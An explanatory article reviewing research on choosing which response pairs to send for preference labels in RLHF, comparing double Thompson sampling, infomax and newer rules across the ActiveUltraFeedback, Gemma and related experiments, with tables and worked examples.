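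Oh and colleagues also found that, with a weak reward model as the judge, some language models won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points. Win rates therefore need a second check. SEA's results rest on win rates from the same rater that supplied the labels. A strong rater such as Skywork makes this failure less likely, but Liu and colleagues don't report benchmark scores that would rule it out.

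Other researchers can repeat the three-rule comparison with the public code. The documentation, *OAT* (Liu, Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2024), still lists SEA, APL and XPO among the supported methods. Its updates since January 2025 concern reinforcement learning, mainly for mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so no one has to choose a pair of responses to compare. Melikidze and colleagues included double Thompson sampling and a form of infomax in their 2026 comparison, but left out the rule that produced SEA's best final model, one draw plus variance.

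## ActiveUltraFeedback, where random pairs did better

Melikidze and colleagues at ETH Zurich presented ActiveUltraFeedback at ICML in 2026. The program runs the query loop over a fixed list of prompts and outputs a dataset of labeled pairs. The team used it to compare nine selection rules. Double Thompson sampling did worse than choosing pairs at random, both for tuning a language model and for training a reward model.

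### Building and testing a dataset

The main run used about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Thirty open language models from 12 families, ranging from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, wrote the candidate responses. The candidates stayed the same throughout a run because no language model was trained on the labels until the dataset was complete.

The ensemble had 20 heads, twice as many as in the Gemini Nano experiment, on a frozen four-billion-parameter backbone, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B. The backbone was already a strong reward model, so its embeddings carried a lot of information about quality before the first label came in. The label counts in this experiment exclude any labels used to train the backbone. After each batch of 64 prompts, the program trained the heads for 100 steps on labels from the whole run so far.

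The simulated rater was Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large language model that scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each score, the program averaged the five possible digits, weighted by the probability the rater gave each one, instead of using the digit the rater wrote. If the rater gave 4 a 40% chance and 5 a 60% chance, the score was 4.6. The response with the higher average over the four criteria won, so a given pair always got the same label. Melikidze and colleagues switched off the rater's reasoning because, with it on, the rater put almost all the probability on one digit for nearly every response, so close responses tied. The same model also wrote one of the 30 candidates, so any bias toward its own style would have affected the labels.

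Once a rule had picked a pair for every prompt, the team trained two new models on the finished dataset. Both started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. The team trained one as a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2. They tuned the other with DPO and tested it on four tasks: GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following precise instructions), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) and AlpacaEval 2 (a win rate decided by a language model). The ensemble that chose the pairs played no part in these tests, so any advantage of a rule came from its labels. The Gemini Nano experiment couldn't fully guarantee this.

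### Nine ways to pick a pair

| Rule | Pair it selects | Responses the rater scores per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two candidates | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random candidates and one of the other three | 4 |
| MaxMin | The best and the worst of all 30, by the rater's scores | 30 |
| DeltaQwen | Qwen3-32B's response, as the winner, and Qwen3-0.6B's | 0 |
| Infomax | The pair with the widest confidence interval for the preference | 2 |
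| Double Thompson sampling | The top response under each of two draws | 2 |
| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst-case chance of winning, and its most dangerous opponent | 2 |
| DRTS | The top response under one draw and the bottom response under another | 2 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair in which one response has the highest optimistic chance of beating the other | 2 |

The last five rules use the ensemble. The team proposed DRTS and DeltaUCB themselves. Both Thompson rules draw each response's reward independently and uniformly between its lower and upper bounds, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues drew a whole reward function.

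The optimistic chance compares one response's upper bound with the other's lower bound, so DeltaUCB normally chooses the response with the highest upper bound and the one with the lowest lower bound. In the earlier example with responses A to D, if the bounds are one standard deviation from the average, A's bounds are about 1.5 and 2.1, and D's are about −3.6 and 0.8. DeltaUCB compares A with D because A's optimistic chance of beating D is 99.7%. MaxMinLCB compares A with B, as double Thompson sampling does.

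ActiveUltraFeedback tried 12 combinations of settings for each rule that uses the ensemble, varying how wide the bounds were, how fast the anchor shrank and how many past labels were available for training. It kept the best combination for DPO and, separately, the best for reward models. For DPO, double Thompson sampling did best when the anchor shrank by 1% per batch, which left less than 0.01% of it after 950 batches. DRTS and DeltaUCB did best when it shrank by 0.1% per batch, which left 39%.

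Random selection has no such settings to tune, yet it beat double Thompson sampling, which had 12 attempts. Poor tuning is therefore less likely to explain the loss, at least within the range of settings the team tried.

### The main results

Before any preference training, Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 0.506 on the four tasks and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The table gives gains over these scores, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

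| Rule | Average gain on the four tasks after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Based on how much scores varied between repeated runs, Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 on the four tasks or 0.02 on RewardBench 2. Double Thompson sampling trails random pairs by 0.023 on the four tasks and 0.054 on RewardBench 2, both well above the thresholds. DRTS differs from double Thompson sampling only in its second pick, but it gained more than five times as much on the four tasks.

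AlpacaEval 2 dominates these averages because the gains on it are much larger than on the other tasks. Without it, double Thompson sampling still does worse than random pairs, with an average gain of 0.019 on the remaining three tasks, compared with 0.036. However, DRTS (0.083) moves slightly ahead of DeltaQwen (0.077) at the top.

The new rules scored lower in repeated runs. Over five random seeds, the average gain on the four tasks was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. But on RewardBench 2 they averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from the single run with random pairs. The main table may show higher figures because picking the best of 12 combinations tends to select lucky runs. Another possible reason is that the repeated runs used settings tuned for DPO. Either way, the evidence that DRTS and DeltaUCB produce better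 reward models than random pairs is weak.

The shortfall of double Thompson sampling is more consistent. The team repeated the comparison with 80,000 prompts from the Skywork dataset, with those and UltraFeedback's prompts combined, and with 272,000 prompts from the Tulu 3 project. Across these prompt sets, double Thompson sampling gained between 0.012 and 0.017 on the four tasks, while random pairs gained between 0.033 and 0.052. Double Thompson sampling also scored lower than random pairs on RewardBench 2 each time, although by only 0.004 with the Skywork prompts.

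### The delta learning hypothesis

DRTS, DeltaUCB and DeltaQwen are all based on an idea from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that the difference in quality between two responses can matter more than how good either one is. A language model can then improve by learning to prefer a weak response over a weaker one, even if its own responses are already better than both.

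Geng and colleagues showed this effect in a simple experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which used an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. When they trained it to imitate responses with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to train it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, the average rose to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Training on pairs in which both responses had three headings had almost no effect. From the pairs that differed, the model had learned to use more headings, and it used far more than any response in the data.

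They then tested the idea on Tulu 3 8B SFT, the model that Melikidze and colleagues later used. They trained it to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without rating any of the responses. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it instead on the Tulu 3 project's own preference data, which included responses from much larger models and roughly $10,000 of scoring by GPT-4o, raised the average to 63.0.

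This can work because whatever the winner and the loser have in common cancels out of the DPO gradient. If both models make the same mistakes but the smaller one makes them more often, the remaining gradient pushes the trained model away from those mistakes. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression. In high dimensions, a student that learns to prefer one teacher's answers over a weaker teacher's usually improves, even if it is already better than both.

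With 21 pairings of Qwen 2.5 models, performance rose as the average gap between winning and losing responses grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Tulu became worse than before training when the 72-billion-parameter model's responses were preferred over those of either the 32-billion or the 14-billion model. In both cases, training lowered the probability of the winners as well as the losers. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because the training then suppresses good behavior. Double Thompson sampling creates a similar situation when it compares two excellent responses from very large models.

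DeltaQwen applies the hypothesis with a much larger gap between the two models, always preferring Qwen3-32B's response to Qwen3-0.6B's, so it needs no labels. It gave the highest average score after DPO but by far the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the dataset's lack of variety. Only two models write all the responses, so a reward model could fit the dataset by recognizing Qwen3-32B's style, which would be little help with responses from other sources.

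### What the datasets contained

Melikidze and colleagues offer the same hypothesis for why double Thompson sampling failed: the rule found high-quality responses, as intended, but its pairs lacked the quality gap needed for training. They report the rater's average scores for the winners and losers under each rule, so readers can check this explanation against the gains.

| Rule | Winners | Losers | Gap |
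|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 |
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 |

After DPO, the four rules with gaps above 1.6 all gained more than 0.11 on the four tasks, and the five with gaps below 1 all gained less than 0.05. This strongly supports the hypothesis, at least for DPO. Among the four rules with large gaps, a larger gap brought no further benefit, which fits a plateau. The plateau can't begin at 0.55 here, though, because random pairs have a gap of 0.96 and gained far less than DeltaQwen. The two studies used different raters and benchmarks, so the same threshold probably doesn't apply to both.

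The table is harder to reconcile with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which found that the quality of the winners matters most and the quality of the losers has a limited effect. The winners in UltraFeedback and DRTS scored almost the same, but the losers differed by nearly two points, and DRTS gained three and a half times as much as UltraFeedback. Double Thompson sampling had better winners than both but gained less.

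The theory in that paper leaves room for this result, however. If winners and losers come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the DPO constant. If winners and losers have the same distribution, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the model doesn't change. Double Thompson sampling comes close to this case, because it draws both responses from the same group of strong models. Once the losers are clearly different from the winners, making them even worse mostly changes the ratio for responses that hardly ever win. That would explain why MaxMin did no better than DeltaQwen despite a gap twice as large.

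Small gaps may also do harm by making the labels less reliable. When two responses score 4.86 and 4.58, a slight bias in the rater can decide the winner. The rater agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time on AlpacaEval data, and its errors are probably most common on close pairs. Melikidze and colleagues don't separate this effect from the effect of low contrast between the responses.

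Reward models follow a different pattern. Infomax, with a gap of 0.51, did slightly better on RewardBench 2 than random pairs and far better than DeltaQwen. It mostly compared small, older models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the models' erratic quality: they sometimes write an excellent response but often fail, so the ensemble is less certain about them. The reward model learned a good deal from Infomax's labels, but they did little for the model tuned with DPO, whose training pairs had mediocre winners. The team suggests that variety matters more than a large gap for training a reward model.

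### The need for weak candidates

If DRTS works by creating large gaps in quality, it should fail when the candidate set contains no poor responses. ActiveUltraFeedback tested this by running DRTS with only some of the 30 models.

| Models that wrote the candidates | Average gain on the four tasks after DPO |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.112 |
| The 15 largest | 0.017 |
| The 15 smallest | 0.073 |
| The 5 largest and the 5 smallest | 0.090 |

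With only the 15 largest models, DRTS gained less than double Thompson sampling did with all 30. DRTS did much better with the 15 smallest models, although their best responses were presumably worse. This comparison between the two sets of models is more convincing than the one between selection rules, because only the candidates changed.

It also limits what DRTS can do for a developer who draws every candidate from one language model. Oh and colleagues tested APL, which also favors large estimated gaps, on candidates drawn from a single model, and APL's one clear benefit over random pairs was stability. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless using a weak rater, random pairs lowered its benchmark accuracy by 12 points on average, with huge differences between seeds, while APL lowered it by 0.4 points.

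The nine rules do not include one that ignores uncertainty and pairs the responses with the highest and lowest average scores in the ensemble. Since the backbone was already a strong reward model, such a rule might have chosen nearly the same pairs as DRTS. The experiment therefore shows that large gaps help with DPO, but not that the uncertainty estimates help.

### The saving in labels

DPO trained a better model on 5,000 to 10,000 labels from pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than on 60,000 labels from pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule or by any of the three older rules that use the ensemble. DRTS and DeltaUCB therefore needed at most a sixth as many labels to beat random pairs. This result differs from the one in the Gemini Nano experiment because random pairs hadn't caught up by the end of the dataset and might never do so.

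Reward models improved more slowly. The new rules needed about 40,000 labels to match what the whole dataset gave without active selection, a saving of only about a third.

Fewer labels don't necessarily mean less computation. Generating all the responses took about 600 GPU hours, scoring them took another 600, and running the selection loop took 32. If GPU time is proportional to the number of responses, collecting 60,000 labels on random pairs would take about 80 GPU hours, because each prompt needs only two responses. Collecting 10,000 labels with DRTS would take about 110, nearly all of it to generate 30 responses per prompt. Needing fewer labels is therefore most valuable when people supply them.

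### Other ways of training on the labels

Double Thompson sampling did better when the team replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO. SimPO is a loss that needs no reference model and corrects for response length.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.036 | 0.135 | 0.181 |
| MaxMin | 0.111 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
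| Infomax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

Double Thompson sampling matched random pairs under IPO and still scored clearly lower under SimPO. Both rules needed large datasets to reach these scores, whereas DRTS and DeltaUCB got close to their best scores with far fewer labels.

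Most of the improvement came from AlpacaEval 2, where double Thompson sampling had the largest gain of any rule under IPO (0.480). On the other three tasks, its average gain under IPO was 0.012, compared with 0.027 for random pairs. Under SimPO, it made the model worse on those tasks, lowering instruction following by 15 percentage points and mathematics by 6.

The IPO results also show that the average gap doesn't fully explain the gains. Double Thompson sampling, with a gap of 0.27, gained about as much as DeltaUCB, with a gap of 2.59. MaxMinLCB chose pairs with nearly the same average scores as double Thompson sampling but gained almost nothing. Unlike MaxMinLCB, double Thompson sampling picks responses partly at random, so its pairs may have been more varied. The training settings also differed, with DPO run for three passes over the data, and IPO and SimPO for one pass at a quarter of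 the learning rate. Infomax's score was negative because training broke down, and the model then solved almost no mathematics problems.

### An earlier pilot with the opposite result

A year earlier, members of the same team had found that double Thompson sampling beat random pairs. In *Active Learning for Sample-Efficient RLHF*, Schneider, Lam and colleagues (2025) used 16 language models to write candidate responses and Llama 3.3 70B to rate them. A reward model trained on pairs from double Thompson sampling scored 0.631 on the original RewardBench, compared with 0.573 for random pairs. After DPO, the IFEval scores were 0.705 and 0.695, a difference small enough to be noise.

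The pilot's labels were probably poor. Its rater gave each response a single overall score, and a reward model trained on the public UltraFeedback data reached 0.747, far above the score for either rule. The 2026 experiment had a better rater, more candidates and several benchmarks, so its result deserves more weight. Both experiments drew each response's reward separately between its bounds, so that choice alone can't explain why the ranking reversed.

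## The 2026 Gemma experiment, which chose pairs by infomax

The group behind the Gemini Nano experiment chose pairs by infomax in its next large study, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari and colleagues, March 2026), although double Thompson sampling had done best in 2024. The paper reports no results for double Thompson sampling, so it can't show which of the two rules is better. But it tests whether an ensemble saves labels when the language model learns throughout collection, with a wider range of prompts than in 2024.

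### The setup

The experiment used a Gemma language model with about nine billion parameters. The roughly 200,000 prompts covered many kinds of task, including multiple-choice mathematics and questions about a passage. The simulated rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and trained on human preference data.

For each prompt in a batch of 64, the current language model wrote 16 responses. Infomax then chose one of the 120 possible pairs, using an ensemble of 100 members with fixed prior networks.

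The variance that infomax maximizes depends on how evenly the members split. If half of them give the first response a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16. If only one member in 100 gives it 10% and the rest give it 90%, the variance is 0.006, and infomax will probably find another pair with higher variance. A single disagreeing member has more influence in double Thompson sampling. If 99 members ranked one response first and one member ranked another first, double Thompson sampling would compare those two about 32% of the time, assuming 16 candidates and up to 30 redraws.

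One of the paper's example prompts is a question about the main reason an article gives for a 1933 order on gold. The two responses in the highest-variance pair gave the same answer, but one supported it with background on the gold standard and the other quoted the article. A label on this pair would mainly show which kind of support the rater prefers.

### Four training schemes

The experiment compared four ways of turning labels into a better language model.

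| Scheme | When the language model learns | What the reward model gives each response |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all the labels are in | One score |
| Periodic | At intervals during collection | One score |
| Online | After every batch | One score |
| Information-directed exploration (infomax) | After every batch | One score for training and 100 for choosing pairs |

Offline training uses only labels on pairs of responses from the starting model, whereas online training, such as SEA, collects each batch of labels on responses from the latest model. At 64 labels per batch, collecting 20,000 labels takes about 313 batches, so the model changes hundreds of times during training.

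The language model learns through a variant of REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that makes responses with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. The reward model supplies the signals, so the language model can also learn from responses that no rater has seen. In one of the updates after each batch, the language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts. The program pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest, and uses each pair in both orders.

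The pairs in that update therefore have large estimated gaps in quality, while the pairs sent to the rater have uncertain outcomes. In ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues found that infomax's labels did little for a language model trained directly on them with DPO but were useful for training a reward model. The Gemma experiment also used its infomax labels to train a reward model.

The program generates 16 responses to choose each pair and another 16 for the extra update, so 20,000 labels require about 640,000 responses.

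### The small positive constant

Language models often improve for a while during RLHF and then get much worse, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". They prevented it by adding a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to every reinforcement signal.

A simplified case shows what the constant does. Suppose the better response $y$ in a pair has a signal of $s$ and the worse response $y'$ has a signal of $-s$. Adding a constant $c$ to both changes the update to

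$$s\big(\nabla\ln\pi(y \mid x) - \nabla\ln\pi(y' \mid x)\big) + c\,\big(\nabla\ln\pi(y \mid x) + \nabla\ln\pi(y' \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the language model. With $s = 0.4$ and $c = 0.05$, the signals are 0.45 and −0.35 instead of 0.4 and −0.4.

The term with $s$ widens the gap between the two responses' probabilities, but both probabilities can fall as it does. Geng and colleagues saw this in their failed DPO runs. The lost probability goes to other text, which may be worse than either response. The term with $c$ counteracts this by pushing both probabilities up.

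In textbook REINFORCE, a constant makes no difference on average. If the responses are random draws from the current model, the expected effect of the constant is

$$c\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y \mid x) = c\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. In the Gemma experiment, however, the program picks responses by their scores or by the ensemble's disagreement, so they are no longer random draws and the terms need not cancel. This may be why such a small change matters.

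Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study a closely related adjustment. They subtract a baseline $V$ from each reward and train on responses that the current model may not have generated. Lowering $V$ emphasizes high-reward responses more, while raising it penalizes low-reward responses more heavily. Adding a positive constant to the signal is the same as lowering $V$ by that amount.

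### How much came from choosing the pairs

With infomax, the language model needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. Periodic and online training also did much better than offline training, though according to a newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, neither matched infomax. Learning while labels were being collected and choosing which pairs to label therefore both seem to have contributed to infomax's result.

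Asghari and colleagues quantify only the combined saving from learning online and choosing pairs by infomax. Separating the two effects would require knowing how many labels plain online training needs to reach the same win rate. If it needed 100,000, learning online would account for a twofold saving and infomax for a further fivefold. If it needed 40,000, learning online would account for a fivefold saving and infomax for a further twofold.

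Even that calculation would not isolate the effect of how pairs are chosen, because the infomax scheme also has a larger reward-model head. The other three schemes compute the score with a single linear layer on top of the backbone. The infomax scheme uses a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, which might learn more from the same labels. The larger head may make little difference, since training also adjusts the backbone, but checking this would require a run with the larger head and no infomax.

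In the Gemini Nano experiment, part of the ensemble's advantage could have come from averaging ten heads when picking the final response. The Gemma design rules out that explanation because a separate single head supplies the rewards that train the language model. The other 100 scores only determine which pairs the rater sees.

The paper illustrates the improvement with a word problem about someone who would have walked 20 km farther at 14 km/h than he did at 10 km/h. The task is to find how far he actually walked. The model from offline training set up the right equation, $d + 20 = \tfrac{7}{5}d$, but wrongly simplified it to $\tfrac{3}{5}d = 20$ and answered that none of the options was correct. The infomax model calculated that the extra 4 km/h would add 20 km over five hours, and correctly answered 50 km. Asghari and colleagues chose their examples to be simple and extreme, so this one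 doesn't show how often infomax corrects such mistakes.

### Evidence from other online experiments

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), the closest follow-up, gives some idea of how much choosing pairs can add to online training. It compares passive online DPO with SEA and with a new method based on SEA. It evaluates the results partly on AlpacaEval 2, whose judge is different from the rater that supplied the labels.

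With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, passive online DPO won 40.5% of comparisons after 38,400 labels. SEA reached 40.6% with 9,300 labels, about a quarter as many, and AERO reached it with 6,600, about a sixth as many. These figures come from single runs. SEA and AERO also train the language model on artificial labels from the ensemble, so the savings do not come from the choice of pairs alone. The results still suggest that an ensemble can save labels even when the baseline learns online.

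AERO also takes up an idea that Asghari and colleagues left for future work, which is to choose the prompts as well as the responses. Each ensemble member votes for its favorite among 20 candidates. If $\hat p_j$ is the share of votes for candidate $j$, the disagreement on a prompt is the vote entropy

$$-\sum_j \hat p_j \ln \hat p_j$$

With ten members, this value is 0 if they all vote for the same response, 0.69 if they split evenly between two, and 2.30 if each votes for a different one. The program divides each batch at the cutoff that best separates high from low values. It sends prompts with high disagreement to the rater, and the ensemble labels the rest.

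Singhal and colleagues tested whether the disagreement matters by sending the same share of prompts to the rater but picking them at random. Over three seeds with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, random picking gave a lower average win rate at every label count they compared. However, AERO's final AlpacaEval score with this model, 11.7%, was too close to SEA's 11.5% for them to claim a clear winner. Their rater was also deterministic, so the labels lacked the randomness of human choices.

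Oh and colleagues suggest that choosing pairs adds little once training is online, because responses from the current model are already so relevant that training on random pairs improves it nearly as much as training on selected ones. If this held generally, most of the saving in the Gemma experiment would come from online learning. But their evidence comes from APL, which has no ensemble, and from models of at most seven billion parameters. They acknowledge that other selection rules might give different results.

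### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues project that infomax with a million labels would match offline training with a billion. To get this figure, they fitted a curve of the following form to the win rates of each scheme:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, $a$ is the number of labels at which the win rate would be 50%, and $b$ determines how quickly the loss rate falls as $n$ grows. With $b = 0.1$, using ten times as many labels reduces the share of lost comparisons by about 21%.

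Setting the two curves equal gives the number of labels that offline training needs to match infomax with $n$ labels:

$$n_{\text{off}} = a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{info}}}\right)^{b_{\text{info}}/b_{\text{off}}}$$

The saving, $n_{\text{off}}/n$, therefore grows in proportion to $n^{(b_{\text{info}}/b_{\text{off}})-1}$. If the two exponents were equal, the saving would stay at tenfold however many labels the developer collected. For the saving to grow from about tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, the infomax exponent has to be about 2.2 times the offline one.

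The projection is very sensitive to that ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that infomax with 20,000 labels and offline training with 200,000 both reach a win rate of 76%, and that the infomax exponent is 0.218, which puts its win rate at about 90% with a million labels. Small changes in the offline exponent then change the projection a lot.

| Offline exponent $b$ | Offline win rate at 20,000 labels | Projected saving at a million labels |
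|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 70.5% | About 2,600-fold |
| 0.10 | 69.8% | About 1,000-fold |
| 0.11 | 69.1% | About 460-fold |

The three offline curves differ by less than 1.5 points at 20,000 labels, but the largest projected saving is more than five times the smallest. A single win rate near 70% measured on 1,000 prompts can have a standard error of about 1.4 points. Fitting a curve through many measurements reduces the error, but the exponent would still have to be estimated very precisely to distinguish a saving of 500 from one of 2,000.

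The shape of the curve matters even more. The formula assumes that the win rate keeps rising toward 100%, but the curves in the Gemini Nano experiment leveled off. If infomax in the example reached 85% instead of 90% with a million labels, offline training with an exponent of 0.10 would need about 22 million labels to match it, or 22 times as many. If offline training leveled off below 85%, it would never reach that win rate.

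The projection also extends far beyond the data, since a billion labels is 5,000 times the 200,000 that come from labeling each prompt once. A developer with a million labels would also have little reason to consider offline training, because periodic and online training already do better. A projection that used plain online training as the baseline would be a better measure of infomax's value.

### Replication and use

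Asghari and colleagues withhold some details needed to reproduce the experiment. Reproducing it is also harder because the rater was Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose weights Google has not released. No other team appears to have published a replication as of late 2026. Singhal and colleagues cite the Gemma paper but do not use its algorithm as a baseline.

The Weekly Salt considers the saving within the simulation well supported, but notes that the whole study relies on a single simulated rater. It cautions that the projected growth may not hold with human raters, other prompts or stronger starting models. The doubt about human raters is especially relevant to infomax, which chooses pairs on which the ensemble disagrees. If human raters are less consistent on those pairs than the simulator is, the reward model will learn less from each label.

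Google may already use related methods. According to the Stanford faculty profile of Benjamin Van Roy, one of the paper's researchers, the DeepMind team he founded developed data-efficient reinforcement-learning technology that Google products use to adapt language models to human feedback. The profile doesn't name the products, mention infomax, or report how many labels the technology saved.

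## How much the quality of the uncertainty estimates matters

Double Thompson sampling uses only the highest-scoring response from each ensemble member it draws. If a member's scores are all doubled, or are wrong for every poor response, the rule still picks the same two responses as long as that member's highest-scoring response stays the same. Infomax uses predicted probabilities, so doubling the scores could change its choice. For double Thompson sampling, an error in the uncertainty estimates matters only if it changes how often each response ranks first.

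### Members that agree and are wrong

Suppose the winner in every label so far was both longer and more thorough than the loser. These labels fit a preference for length and a preference for thoroughness equally well, so a good posterior would include both. If every ensemble member instead scores answers by length, each ranks some padded answer first, and the rule compares padded answers with one another.

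Such a mistake tends to last because comparing two padded answers reveals little about the weight on length. The information a label gives about a feature's weight grows with the square of the difference in that feature between the two responses. If two padded answers differ by 30 words and two random answers differ by 300, a label on the padded pair gives about a hundredth as much information about the weight on length, assuming raters find both pairs equally hard to judge. Passive sampling would therefore correct the mistake sooner than double Thompson sampling. The anchors and prior networks described earlier are meant to keep members from agreeing before the labels justify it, but they can't help if the shared embedding doesn't distinguish length from thoroughness.

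### Members that differ only by noise

The opposite problem is disagreement that is unrelated to the raters. Suppose one of 100 candidates is two points better than the other 99, which are equally good. It would beat any of them 88% of the time. Suppose also that each draw adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every candidate's reward.

The best response then ranks first in 32% of draws, because the highest of the other 99 noisy scores is typically about 2.5 points above those responses' true level. Double Thompson sampling leaves the best response out of 46% of its comparisons, and those labels compare inferior responses that are equally good. With 16 candidates, the best response ranks first in 59% of draws and is missing from 16% of comparisons. A larger candidate set makes the rule more vulnerable to noise because each extra candidate may score highest by chance.

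How much an ensemble's members disagree doesn't show whether the ensemble is any good, because members with purely random scores would disagree the most. The disagreement has to help predict labels, which is why Dwaracherla and colleagues checked their ensemble's joint loss.

### A spread that is too narrow or too wide

Members can disagree about the right things but by too much or too little. Suppose that, of 100 candidates, the leader has an average score of 6, a rival has 5, and the other 98 have 0 each. The useful comparison is between the leader and the rival. The table shows how often double Thompson sampling makes that comparison, with up to 30 redraws, if every draw gives each candidate an independent, normally distributed score around its average.

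| Standard deviation of each score | Comparisons between the leader and the rival |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 4 | 4% |

If the spread is too narrow, the leader wins almost every redraw, and the fallback pairs it with a random candidate. If the spread is too wide, poor responses often rank first by luck, and the rule picks pairs almost at random. Between these extremes, the rule still works well despite quite large errors. Doubling the spread from 0.5 to 1 hardly matters, but halving it to 0.25 nearly eliminates the useful comparison.

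Much of this tolerance comes from the redraws. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the rival outscores the leader in only 8% of draws, but 30 attempts will usually include at least one such draw. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which makes one draw per choice, would try the rival 8% of the time.

The method of drawing scores can also alter their spread. Melikidze and colleagues set each response's bounds $\beta$ standard deviations above and below its mean score across heads, then draw uniformly between them. The standard deviation of these draws is $\beta/\sqrt{3}$ times the original, so with $\beta = 1$ they are only 58% as spread out as the heads' scores. Tuning $\beta$ can restore the overall spread, but not the correlations between different responses' scores.

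### Responses that rise and fall together

Uncertainty about the rewards of two near-identical responses is usually shared. Suppose responses A and B give the same answer in almost the same words, but A's phrasing always makes its reward 0.1 points higher. Raters will either like or dislike this kind of answer, with equal probability. A third response, C, takes a different approach and has a known reward of 0.

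| Reward function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters like the shared answer | 2.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Raters dislike the shared answer | −1.9 | −2 | 0 |

If each draw selects a whole reward function, A always outranks B. A ranks first in half of the draws and C in the other half, so double Thompson sampling compares A with C. The label is very useful because the chance that raters like the shared answer rises from 50% to 87% if A wins and falls to 11% if C wins.

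Now suppose the program keeps only the range of each response's score and draws each score independently and uniformly from its range. A's range runs from −1.9 to 2.1 and B's from −2 to 2, so both have a width of 4. The chance that B outranks A is

$$\frac{(4-0.1)^2}{2 \times 4^2} = 47.5\%$$

although B is worse under every reward function that fits the data. The pairs change accordingly.

| Pair | Whole reward functions | Independent draws |
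|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0% | 47% |
| A and C | 100% | 28% |
| B and C | 0% | 25% |

Nearly half of the labels now compare A with B. A has a 52.5% chance of winning under both reward functions, so those labels are almost useless.

The problem gets worse with more near-copies. If ten responses share the same uncertain answer, independent draws put all ten below C only about one time in a thousand, although the true chance is one in two. The rule then almost never selects C and uses nearly all its labels to compare the copies with each other. This could easily happen when many strong models answer the same factual or mathematical question.

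### Could this explain the ActiveUltraFeedback result?

The version of double Thompson sampling in ActiveUltraFeedback makes independent draws of this kind. This may have caused the rule's poor result, but nobody has shown that it did.

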